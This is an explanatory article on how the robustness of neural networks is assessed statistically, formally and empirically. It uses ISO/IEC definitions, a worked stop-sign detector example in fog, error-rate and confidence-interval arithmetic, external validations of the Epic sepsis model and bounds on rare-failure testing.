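# Statistical, Formal and Empirical Assessment of AI Robustness

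## What robustness means and how the three approaches are defined

A neural network is a computer program built from many simple processing elements joined by weighted links. Each element takes in numbers, applies a non-linear function to them (a threshold, for instance) and passes the result to other elements or presents it as output. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, called the training dataset. Such networks recognise objects in photographs, transcribe speech and help steer vehicles. Engineers usually cannot tell from the weights what a network will do with a new input, and sometimes a very small change to an input changes the output. Robustness assessment determines how well a network performs when its inputs and surroundings change.

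Much of the vocabulary comes from standards bodies. A joint AI subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) surveys the available methods in its technical report TR 24029-1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021). The report defines robustness as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". According to a note to the definition, the report deals mainly with changes in the input data, though the term also covers hardware failure and other problems.

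Robustness therefore presupposes performance, a numerical measure of how well the system turns inputs into correct outputs. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft for a later part of the series, distinguishes performance, which concerns typical conditions, from robustness, which concerns what happens to that performance in alternate, extreme or unwanted conditions. A system can perform well without being robust, and a robust system can have mediocre performance.

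### A stop-sign detector meets fog

Suppose a car has a camera system that labels every image "stop sign" or "no stop sign". Its makers trained and tested it in clear weather, and now it is being used in fog.

Suppose that engineers test it on 1,000 clear images, 200 of which show a stop sign, and then on the same 1,000 scenes in fog. (The counts are invented for illustration.) They sort every answer by what the image really showed and by what the system answered. The resulting table is a confusion matrix:

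| | System answers "stop sign" | System answers "no stop sign" |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop sign present** (200 images) | True positives: 190 clear, 150 fog | False negatives: 10 clear, 50 fog |
| **No stop sign present** (800 images) | False positives: 8 clear, 4 fog | True negatives: 792 clear, 796 fog |

A false positive is a false alarm: the car brakes for a sign that does not exist. A false negative is a miss, and the car drives through the junction. Two rates follow from the counts, written here with the abbreviations TP, TN, FP and FN for the four cells:

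$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN} \qquad\qquad \text{false negative rate} = \frac{FN}{FN + TP}$$

The false positive rate is the share of sign-free images that the system wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of images with a sign that it misses. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022) gives the same formula for the false positive rate. It also defines recall as the share of real positives that the system catches, so the false negative rate is 1 minus recall.

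In clear weather the detector has a false positive rate of 1% (8 of 800) and a false negative rate of 5% (10 of 200). In fog the false positive rate drops to 0.5%, because the detector picks up less and so reports less, and the false negative rate rises to 25%. Judged by false positives alone, the detector would seem to work better in fog.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, also understates the damage. It falls only from 98.2% to 94.6% while the number of misses grows fivefold, because four images in five contain no sign and the system still gets nearly all of those right. A detector that always answered "no stop sign" would score 80% on this test, and 99% on a road where one image in a hundred shows a stop sign. ISO/IEC warns that accuracy can overstate how good a classifier is when one class dominates the data. A claim that a system "keeps its performance" in fog means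 little unless it specifies the measure of performance.

### Why nobody can test "any circumstances"

The ISO definition requires performance under *any* circumstances, which no test can establish, partly because there are too many possible inputs. The second part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), counts them for an image network. A colour image with $n$ pixels has three colour channels per pixel and 256 levels per channel, so there are at most $256^{3n}$ different images. For a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels, that is $256^{3072}$, or roughly $10^{7398}$. Testing a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $10^{27}$. Text has no such bound, because the number of valid English sentences is infinite. ISO/IEC concluded in 2021 that the inputs in a test are unlikely to vary enough to give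 any guarantee about performance.

Nearly all of those images are coloured static that no camera will ever record, so it hardly matters what the network does with them. Somebody still has to decide which images do matter, and the phrase "any circumstances" gives no basis for choosing them.

A second difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing power. In thick enough fog, no trace of the sign reaches the lens, so every possible detector fails and we learn nothing about this detector from its failure. The 2021 report makes a related point about the goal that a network should be "robust to inputs dissimilar to those on which it has been trained". That goal is too vague to test, because the same network can meet it or fail it completely depending on which dissimilar input the tester picks.

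In practice, robustness means that an AI system maintains its level of performance when *specified* circumstances change. A testable claim for the camera would be that its false negative rate stays below 10% in fog with visibility down to 100 metres. The claim includes the change, the measure and the acceptance threshold, which is the value that separates a pass from a fail. If the foggy images above meet that visibility condition, the detector fails because its false negative rate on them is 25%.

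### Perturbations and the domain of use

A perturbation is a specified change to the input. It can be a single event, such as a URL appended to a social media post, or a dimension along which conditions vary, such as the density of fog. The 2025 ISO/IEC draft also lists power-line noise in heart recordings, unfamiliar accents in speech, and ageing sensors. Some perturbations are deliberate, as in an adversarial example, which is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make the network err.

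Whoever specifies a perturbation should also specify how a robust system ought to respond, including whether its output must stay exactly the same or may change within a limit. A sensible requirement for the stop-sign detector might be that it must still answer "stop sign" in moderate fog, though its stated confidence may fall. The draft also allows for robustness by organisational means. A car that recognises fog and hands control to the driver can count as robust even though its sign detector barely works in fog, but the assessors then have to test the fog recognition and the handover.

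The domain of use is the range of inputs and conditions that the designers intend the system to handle, and they describe it through attributes. In an example from the 2023 standard, the domain of a face-capture system might require a face to be at least 40 by 40 pixels and more than 70% visible. For the stop-sign camera, the attributes could be the distance to the sign, its size in the image, how much of it a branch may cover, the time of day and the visibility in metres. ISO/IEC calls robustness "inseparable from the domain" in which a network operates.

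In-domain robustness concerns rare events, outliers and noise within a system's documented domain. The 2025 draft also includes adversarial examples here. Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness concerns conditions outside that domain. The draft illustrates both with a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany. Background chatter and a cheap microphone are in-domain problems, while a speaker of Austrian German is an out-of-distribution one. Users can learn from tests on Austrian speakers what to expect if they use the recogniser in Austria, but such tests do not make it a product designed for Austria.

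Whether fog counts as an in-domain condition depends on how the camera's designers described the domain. If they wrote "visibility down to 100 metres", moderate fog is in-domain and a failure there breaches the specification. If they wrote "clear weather only", the same fog is out-of-distribution and the same failure shows a limit of the product, even though the physics and the 25% miss rate are unchanged. A manufacturer can therefore reclassify an embarrassing result by redrafting the domain description, which is a good reason to read that description before the test results.

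A system can also leave its intended conditions when every input is familiar but the mix of inputs changes. The draft's example is a recogniser meant for equal numbers of male and female speakers that ends up with 80% men. The same can happen with the stop-sign camera. Suppose its domain includes fog, and the designers expected fog in 5% of encounters with a stop sign. At the rates above, the overall false negative rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%. If the car is sold on a coast where 40% of those encounters happen in fog, the rate rises to 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 25% = 13%, more than double, even though the designers had listed every condition. The draft classifies such cases somewhat inconsistently, since its definitions count differently distributed data as out-of-distribution but it discusses distribution shift under in-domain assessment.

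### Three ways of gathering evidence

ISO/IEC sorts the methods of assessment in the 2021 report into three groups.

*Statistical methods* measure robustness reproducibly on specified datasets, and the assessor compares the results with one or more thresholds. The confusion matrix for foggy conditions above is this kind of evidence. According to the report, these are the most common methods.

*Formal methods* rest on mathematical proof that a property holds over a whole domain, including all the inputs that nobody ever tried. The report asks for a "sound" proof, meaning that the method never declares a property proved when it is false. For the camera, let $f(x)$ be the answer to an image $x$ that the system classifies correctly. A typical property is that

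$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every image } x' \text{ in which no pixel value differs from } x \text{ by more than } \varepsilon.$$

This property is local because it covers every such variation of one image but does not cover other images in the dataset. It also does not cover fog unless someone first describes fog mathematically.

*Empirical methods* rely on experimentation, observation and expert judgement. The report names three: field trials, in which people try the system in the real situations it is intended for, perhaps with a restricted group of users; a posteriori testing, in which assessors judge outputs after the system has produced them; and benchmarking, in which several systems compete on a shared task. A field trial of the camera would mean driving the car on foggy roads with an engineer on board.

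Each group answers a different question for the assessor, and a second question once conditions change. The last column applies them to the camera.

| Approach | Question it answers | Question when conditions change | The stop-sign camera in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Does the system reach a target threshold? | How does the measured performance shift? | Is the false negative rate on a fixed set of foggy images below 10%? |
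| Formal | Is the property provable on the domain of use? | Do the new conditions still belong to the domain where the proof holds? | Does every image within a defined range of haze around this one still yield "stop sign"? |
| Empirical | Is the observed behaviour satisfactory? | Do the properties still hold in other scenarios? | Do the engineers who ride along find that the car stops where it should? |

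Formal methods are clearly distinct from the other two approaches because they rely on proof rather than on observing the system at work. According to the 2023 ISO/IEC standard, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving it takes some form of formal analysis. The division between statistical and empirical methods is a choice, and the 2021 report presents it as one. The report separates them because another laboratory can reproduce a statistical measure exactly, while an empirical result may not be reproducible once it includes subjective assessment. Benchmarking is an odd fit for the empirical category, since a fixed dataset with a fixed scoring rule is about as reproducible as anything in the field.

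The report describes the three approaches as partial indicators of robustness that an assessor has to combine. It gives empirical methods a supplementary role, for cases where statistics and proof are insufficient or not viable. It also describes a weakness of formal methods, which is that analysts usually have to approximate because modern networks and their inputs are so large.

The report also sets out a six-step workflow for all three approaches. The assessor (1) states the robustness goals and the metrics for judging whether the system meets them, (2) plans the tests and writes a testing protocol, (3) runs the tests in the real world, in simulation or both, (4) analyses the results with the chosen metrics, (5) interprets the analysis and (6) decides whether the system has met the goals. If it has not, the assessor returns to whichever earlier step needs correcting. The permitted changes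 include modifying the metrics, so an assessor could keep changing them until the system passes. The 2025 draft is stricter and requires the threshold to be set before the assessment begins.

### Two meanings of "empirical"

Machine-learning researchers use the word "empirical" differently from ISO, which causes confusion. In ISO's scheme, it refers to observation and expert judgement. In the research literature, "empirical robustness" means robustness measured by perturbing or attacking a model, as opposed to "certified robustness", which is proved.

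*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026), a paper on networks that analyse program code, defines empirical and certified robustness. A model is empirically robust if it gives the same predictions for adversarial examples as for the original samples. It is certifiably robust around an input if no alteration within a calculated bound can change the prediction. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) also divides defences against adversarial attacks into empirical and certified ones.

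Empirical and certified robustness results fail in different ways. Researchers establish empirical robustness by trying many attacks and reporting the accuracy that remains, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it, and a stronger attack can overturn the figure. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of work on certified networks, describes a recurring pattern in which researchers propose a defence, show that it works against known attacks, and then see stronger or better-tuned attacks weaken it. Certificates are rigorous but often conservative, so a network may withstand more than anyone can prove.

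Most published results on "empirical robustness" are *statistical* in ISO's terms. They don't require a panel of experts, and another team that runs the same attack on the same test set should get close to the same number. The 2025 draft, which covers only statistical methods, includes adversarial testing and added random noise among its examples.

A "certified" guarantee is not always a formal one. Randomised smoothing, a popular way to certify a network, adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the network's most common prediction. The certified tolerance grows with how consistently the network gives that prediction. Because this consistency is estimated from a sample, the certificate is only probabilistic, as *Lipschitz Thinking* points out.

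Engineers in industry have adopted a modified version of the researchers' usage. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes the procedures of Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI for safety-critical systems. It calls testing by sampling and perturbation "empirical robustness" and contrasts this with "formal robustness". It credits progress in formal robustness to both formal and statistical verification techniques. Yet the paper also quotes ISO's definition of robustness. A safety engineer who reads that a supplier "evaluated robustness empirically" has to ask whether a person watched the car in fog or a script added blur to a folder of images.

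## Measuring error rates on datasets under changed conditions

The simplest statistical test of robustness measures a system's performance under normal conditions and under changed ones, then compares the results. In its 2025 draft, ISO/IEC calls this "assessment based on performance drops". The arithmetic is easy, and mistakes usually come from the choice of data and metric and from how the tester accounts for chance.

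### How to measure a performance drop

Suppose the makers of the stop-sign camera improve their detector and run a larger test, using 1,000 images with a stop sign and 9,000 without, in clear weather and in fog. (These counts are invented too.) They would follow five steps.

1. Choose data for both conditions. The clear images have to represent the domain of use, and the foggy ones should differ from them in the fog and in as little else as possible.
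2. Fix the version of the model. ISO/IEC's 2021 report makes the model's settings one of its four criteria for statistical methods, because settings such as the numerical precision of the weights can affect the result. If the manufacturer compresses the network to fit a cheaper chip, the compressed network is the one to test.
3. Choose a metric that matches the harm. A firm that sorts job applications by AI, in an example from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), might want high recall, so as not to lose strong candidates, or high precision, so as to keep out weak ones. (Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real.) For a car that must not run a stop sign, the obvious choice is the false negative rate.
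4. Set the acceptance threshold before anyone sees a result. Here, the false negative rate may rise by at most 5 percentage points and must stay below 10% in fog.
5. Run the model on both sets, compute the metric for each and compare the results with the threshold.

| | Clear | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Misses (of 1,000 images with a sign) | 20 | 80 |
| False alarms (of 9,000 without) | 90 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 98.90% | 98.75% |
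| False negative rate | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| False positive rate | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Accuracy again understates the effect of the fog, this time because the fog adds 60 misses but removes 45 false alarms. A manufacturer using accuracy as the metric, with a tolerance of one percentage point, would have passed a detector that misses four times as many signs in fog as without it.

The detector meets only one of the threshold's two limits on the false negative rate. Its rate of 8% is below 10%, but the rise of 6 points is too large. Both limits are useful. A detector that missed 30% of signs in clear weather and 31% in fog would easily satisfy the limit on the rise, but it would miss too many signs to be used in a car.

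### How far chance could have moved the result

Another 1,000 images would have given slightly different counts. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. The usual starting point is the standard error, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper on the testing of language models, gives for right-or-wrong items as

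$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the observed rate and $n$ the number of items. The interval is then $p \pm 1.96 \times SE$. For the clear images this gives 2% ± 0.9 points.

This formula works well for rates near the middle of the scale and badly near zero, where a good detector's error rates should be. With no misses at all in 1,000 images it gives a standard error of zero, as if the test had proved the detector perfect. The Wilson interval avoids the problem:

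$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} \qquad \text{with } z = 1.96$$

With no misses in 1,000 images, the confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 0 to about 0.4%. For the observed counts, it runs from 1.3% to 3.1% in clear weather and from 6.5% to 9.8% in fog. These two intervals are far apart, so chance is a poor explanation for the extra misses in fog. The upper end of the fog interval is just under the 10% limit.

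That last result depends on the number of sign images in the test. If the makers had used only 200 and missed 16, the miss rate would still be 8%, but the interval would run from 5.0% to 12.6%, and they could not rule out a true miss rate above the limit. The 9,000 other images make the test larger but give no information about misses, because they contain no signs.

Accuracy is an even less useful measure once we account for chance. If the clear and foggy images come from separate datasets, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a gain of 0.15 points to a loss of 0.45. Because this interval includes zero, a tester who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the experiment had found no effect of fog.

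### The same scenes or different ones

Testers can build the foggy set in two ways, and each requires a different significance test. In paired data, every foggy image is matched with a clear image of the same scene. ISO/IEC calls the two a minimal pair, because they should differ only in the condition under test. Testers can instead collect two separate datasets, which may differ in size and source.

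With paired data, each of the 1,000 sign scenes belongs to one of four groups. Suppose the detector finds the sign in both versions of 915 scenes, misses it in both versions of 15, misses it only in clear weather in 5 and misses it only in fog in 65. The 930 scenes with the same outcome in both versions say nothing about the direction of the effect. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 70. If fog made no difference, each of those would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and a split of 65 to 5 would be all but impossible. The test statistic is

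$$\frac{(65-5)^2}{65+5} = 51.4$$

and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

When the datasets are separate, scenes cannot be paired across them, so the tester can only compare the two overall error rates. The two-proportion test divides the difference between the rates by its standard error. Here that gives 6 / 0.97 = 6.2, which is above the critical value of 1.96. When the counts are very small, Fisher's exact test is safer.

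Fog's effect in this example is large enough to detect with either design. The choice matters more for a light mist that raises the misses from 20 to 30. With separate datasets, the test statistic is 1.4, which is not significant. Suppose instead that the scenes are the same, and the detector misses 12 of them only in mist and 2 only in clear air. The effect is then significant, because an exact version of McNemar's test gives a probability of about 1.3% that a split at least this uneven would arise by chance. Miller finds the same advantage when two language models answer the same questions. By his formula, if the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference without requiring extra data.

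Pairing images of the same scene under both conditions often makes the test less realistic. Photographing the same junction from the same spot in sun and in fog is slow, so most testers add the fog with software, and the result is only as good as the simulated fog. Unpaired photographs of real fog avoid this problem, but they may come mostly from coastal roads on early winter mornings. The measured drop in accuracy then includes the effects of low sun and unfamiliar roads, which no significance test can separate from the effect of the fog.

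Paired data also allow a test without labels. A tester who doesn't know which scenes contain a sign can still count how often the answer changes between the two versions. In the example, it changes in 70 of the 1,000 scenes. This is more than the net rise of 60 errors because in 5 scenes the fog turned a miss into a correct answer.

Statistical significance does not determine whether the detector passes. With a million images per condition, a rise in the error rate from 2.0% to 2.1% would be highly significant but hardly matter. In the paired fog test, the 95% interval for the rise is 4.4 to 7.6 points, which includes the limit of 5. The detector fails if the assessor compares the measured rise with the limit, as the ISO/IEC draft does, but the true rise could be slightly below 5. A cautious assessor would require the whole interval to be under the limit, so the manufacturer would have to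 collect enough data to show that it is.

### Moving the cut-off

A stop sign detector usually computes a score, say between 0 and 1, and classifies an image as containing a stop sign when the score exceeds a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more signs but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. The false negative and false positive rates therefore describe the network at one particular cut-off.

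The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen image with a sign gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means some cut-off separates the two groups perfectly.

*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) reports a 15-month test, run by the developers in emergency care, of an alert for severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Lowering the alert's cut-off caught more cases but raised more false alarms. With a cut-off of 0.05, the alert caught 76.4% of cases and raised a median of 9.6 false alarms a day. With a cut-off of 0.036, it caught 80.1% and raised a median of 12.0. The hospital has to decide whether catching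 one more case in every 27 is worth a quarter more false alarms.

In fog the detector misses more signs and raises fewer false alarms, which would also happen if somebody raised the cut-off in clear weather. Fog may have lowered all the scores by a similar amount, or it may have made signs and non-signs harder to tell apart. To find out, the engineers can lower the cut-off on the foggy images until the false alarms return to 90. Suppose the misses then fall from 80 to 50. At the same false positive rate of 1%, the detector misses 2% of signs in clear weather and 5% in fog. Half of the 6-point rise in the miss rate came from the shift in scores, and lowering the cut-off in fog would remove it, provided that the car can recognise fog and switch. The other 3 points arose because signs and non-signs became harder to tell apart, and only a better network or camera will recover them.

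### Why most alarms can be false when targets are rare

In clear weather the detector flags 1% of images without a sign, which sounds like very few false alarms. In the test set it is. The detector raises 980 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so 92% of its alarms are right. But one test image in ten shows a stop sign, and on a real road it might be one frame in a thousand. Out of 100,000 frames, 100 would then show a sign and 99,900 would not:

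- correct alarms: 98% of 100 = 98
- false alarms: 1% of 99,900 = 999

Only 98 of 1,097 alarms, or 9%, would be right. Nothing about the detector has changed. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs are real targets,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \times \pi}{\text{recall} \times \pi + \text{false positive rate} \times (1-\pi)}$$

When $\pi$ is small, the second term in the denominator dominates unless the false positive rate is even smaller. The two error rates do not depend on how many targets the test set contains, but precision and accuracy do, so a tester who reports precision from a balanced test set has to recalculate it for the setting where the system will be used. Medical papers call precision "positive predictive value", recall "sensitivity", and 1 minus the false positive rate "specificity".

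In the emergency-care trial, the sepsis alert had a false positive rate of 4.7% and a positive predictive value of 5.8%, or about 16 false alarms for every correct one. Those figures imply that roughly 4 patients in 1,000 had sepsis. The same arithmetic applies to police cameras used to search a crowd for a few wanted people.

### The Epic sepsis model in other hospitals

In medicine, external validation means repeating a performance test in a new setting. A well-known example is the case of a sepsis alarm that the software company Epic Systems sold to hundreds of US hospitals. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic had developed the alarm using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

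In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. The model had an AUC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, according to the 2026 review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. At these rates, the model catches about 23 cases, misses 47 and raises 170 false alerts per 1,000 hospitalisations. Epic had claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

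The gap between Epic's results and Michigan's comes partly from differences in how performance was measured. The Michigan team defined sepsis differently and left out scores that the model produced after a clinician had already intervened, when an alarm is of little use. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one member of the team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The setting also matters. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of nine networked US hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

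Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters in four health systems that had done so. They used one definition of sepsis throughout and ran the old version silently in the background, so both versions scored the same patients. The new version was better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. For comparison they chose, at each site, the cut-off that caught 60% of cases:

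| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cut-off that catches 60% (scale 0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

A cut-off does not transfer well between hospitals. A Michigan hospital that copied Emory's setting of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and perhaps far fewer. The share of alarms that are false also depends on the base rate. MetroHealth has a third of Oregon's false positive rate, but a larger share of its alarms are false because sepsis is less than a third as common there.

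These results probably overstate the model's performance somewhat. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis during that period. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The new alarms were also live, so they could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and that order would itself help the patient meet the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues note this risk, though sepsis rates at the four sites did not change after the launch.

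The result also depends on what counts as one test item. The model issues a new score for each patient every 15 minutes. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area in two ways, both times using the same version of the model, which Epic ships without local tuning. The first analysis counted each hospitalisation once, by its highest score (for patients with sepsis, the highest in the eight hours before onset), and found an AUC of 0.86 and 6 false alerts for every true one. The second checked, hour by hour, whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within the next eight hours, and found an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

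Tuttle and colleagues consider the first method biased because it uses knowledge of when sepsis began to pick the score and doesn't count false alarms earlier in that patient's stay. The second method is closer to how a nurse experiences the alarms, but its results depend on the chosen time windows. The gap between the two methods was much smaller in the four-system study, so the untuned model and the choice of windows may partly explain the 0.62. A hospital comparing two published AUCs should first check that both studies counted the same thing.

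### When test items resemble one another

Repeated scores for one patient can also make confidence intervals too narrow. The standard error formula assumes independent items, but a patient who gives a misleading score at noon will probably do so again at 12:15. Similarly, if the 1,000 sign images are ten video frames each of 100 signs, a sign half hidden by a branch may cause ten misses, and the test contains far less evidence than 1,000 unrelated images would.

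Statisticians call such groups clusters. Miller recommends a correction from the social sciences:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{clusters } k}\;\sum_{a<b} d_{ka}\,d_{kb}$$

Here $d_{ka}$ is the difference between the score on item $a$ in cluster $k$ and the average score. The sum runs over every pair of items within a cluster, and a pair adds a positive amount when both scores lie on the same side of the average. If the items in a cluster are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and the formula reduces to the old one. If the model always gets the items in a cluster all right or all wrong, each cluster counts as a single item. For clusters of equal size $m$ whose items have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance is multiplied by $1 + (m-1)\rho$.

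With ten frames per sign and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 5.5, so the 1,000 images carry as much information as about 182 independent ones. The interval for the false negative rate in fog widens from 6.5–9.8% to roughly 5–13%, and the detector no longer clearly meets the 10% limit, even though its outputs are the same. McNemar's test and the two-proportion test also ignore the correlation between frames, so they need a clustered version when the frames come from video.

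Miller measured the effect on three language-model tests, using Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test gives about as much precision as 1,030 independent questions would. The standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics problems in several languages, and by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test. Miller therefore judged that the confidence intervals for reading comprehension in Meta's Llama 3 report were probably too narrow.

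Error bars can also be too wide for some claims. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on one fixed set of questions) from generalised accuracy (performance on all similar questions that the set might have contained). The usual standard error is appropriate for generalised accuracy but overstates the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy. In a comparison of 22 language models on three public benchmarks, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, according to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*. A claim about robustness to fog should refer to generalised accuracy, because drivers will meet scenes other than those in the 1,000 test images.

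Keller and colleagues propose generalised linear mixed models, a type of regression that estimates how difficult each question is and how able each system is. On the NIST data, these often gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions about the questions. They also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question, which a simple average doesn't show. The AI systems scored about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. On the tables they tended to get the same questions right or wrong each time, while on the arguments their answers to the same question varied more from run to run. Repeated runs reduce the second kind of variation. The stop-sign camera always gives the same answer for the same image, so rerunning the test adds nothing, and the only way to narrow the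 interval is to photograph more signs.

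## Estimating the probability of rare failures

A detector that misses no signs in 1,000 foggy images may still miss one in 300. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 300 in half a minute, so the detector's developers need evidence about much smaller probabilities. They can get some of this evidence without taking more photographs, by randomly perturbing one image many times and counting how often the detector errs.

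### Drawing perturbations at random

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, define the quantity to estimate. The tester needs a network, a property function and an input model. The property function $s(x)$ is negative while the network behaves correctly and zero or positive when it fails. For the stop-sign camera, $s$ could be the highest score of any other answer minus the score for "stop sign". The input model $D$ is a probability distribution over perturbed inputs. The failure probability is then

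$$p = P_{X \sim D}\big(s(X) \ge 0\big)$$

The direct way to estimate $p$ is to draw $n$ inputs from $D$, count the $k$ failures and report $k/n$. The standard error of this estimate, as a fraction of $p$ itself, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Estimating a failure probability $p$ with a relative error of 10% takes $100/p$ samples, enough to produce about 100 failures on average. If the network fails on one in a billion inputs, that is 100 billion samples.

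The failure probability depends on $D$ as much as on the network. Suppose the detector fails exactly when visibility is below 60 metres. A tester who draws visibility evenly between 50 and 500 metres gets a failure probability of 10/450, or 2.2%. One who draws it evenly between 100 and 500 metres gets zero. One who draws it from weather records, where it is below 60 metres in one hour out of 10,000, gets 0.01%. Each estimate is correct for its own distribution, but a buyer who sees only the number cannot tell which distribution the tester used.

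### When no failure appears

Testers often see no failures. The estimate $k/n$ is then zero, which shouldn't be taken as the true value of $p$, but the test still gives an upper confidence limit on $p$.

If every test fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ tests all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The tester wants this chance to be at most $\alpha$, say 5%, for any failure probability as high as the one to be ruled out:

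$$(1-p)^n \le \alpha \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The inequality reverses because $\ln(1-p)$ is negative. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$, so $n$ is about $3/p$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free tests, 95% confidence | Failure-free tests, 99% confidence |
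|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

Raising the confidence is cheap, while each further factor of ten in reliability costs ten times as many tests.

Even good systems often fail such a test. If the target failure probability is 1 in 10,000, a detector with a true failure probability of 1 in 100,000 still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tests. A plan that allows one failure rejects fewer good systems, but it needs about 47,000 tests for the same confidence. The tester has to choose the plan beforehand, because extending the test after each failure will let too many bad systems pass.

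The bound also assumes that the tests are independent and drawn from the distribution of inputs the system will face in use. Thirty thousand video frames of 3,000 signs can provide much less information than 30,000 independent tests, because frames of the same sign tend to be correlated.

### How much reliability can testing demonstrate?

Aviation engineers faced this problem before neural networks were used in cars. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined software whose failure could kill people, which was usually required to have a failure probability of $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-9}$ for a mission of one to ten hours. A system that just meets $10^{-9}$ over ten hours fails on average once in $10^{10}$ hours, so the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with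 10,000 copies. If a test that stops at the first failure has a 5% chance of rejecting a good system, it also has a more than 50% chance of accepting one with ten times the failure rate.

Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. The first, reliability growth modelling, extrapolates from the falling failure rate as programmers find and fix bugs. For six experimental programs, the expected time to find the last bug that had to be fixed ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even generously assuming that the early trend continued. The second is redundancy, in which separate teams write versions of the program and the versions vote on the output. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail independently, they fail together far less often. But independence is a claim about very rare events, so testing it takes as long as testing the reliability directly. A carmaker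 who adds a radar to the camera and multiplies the two failure probabilities also assumes independence, which heavy rain could easily make false.

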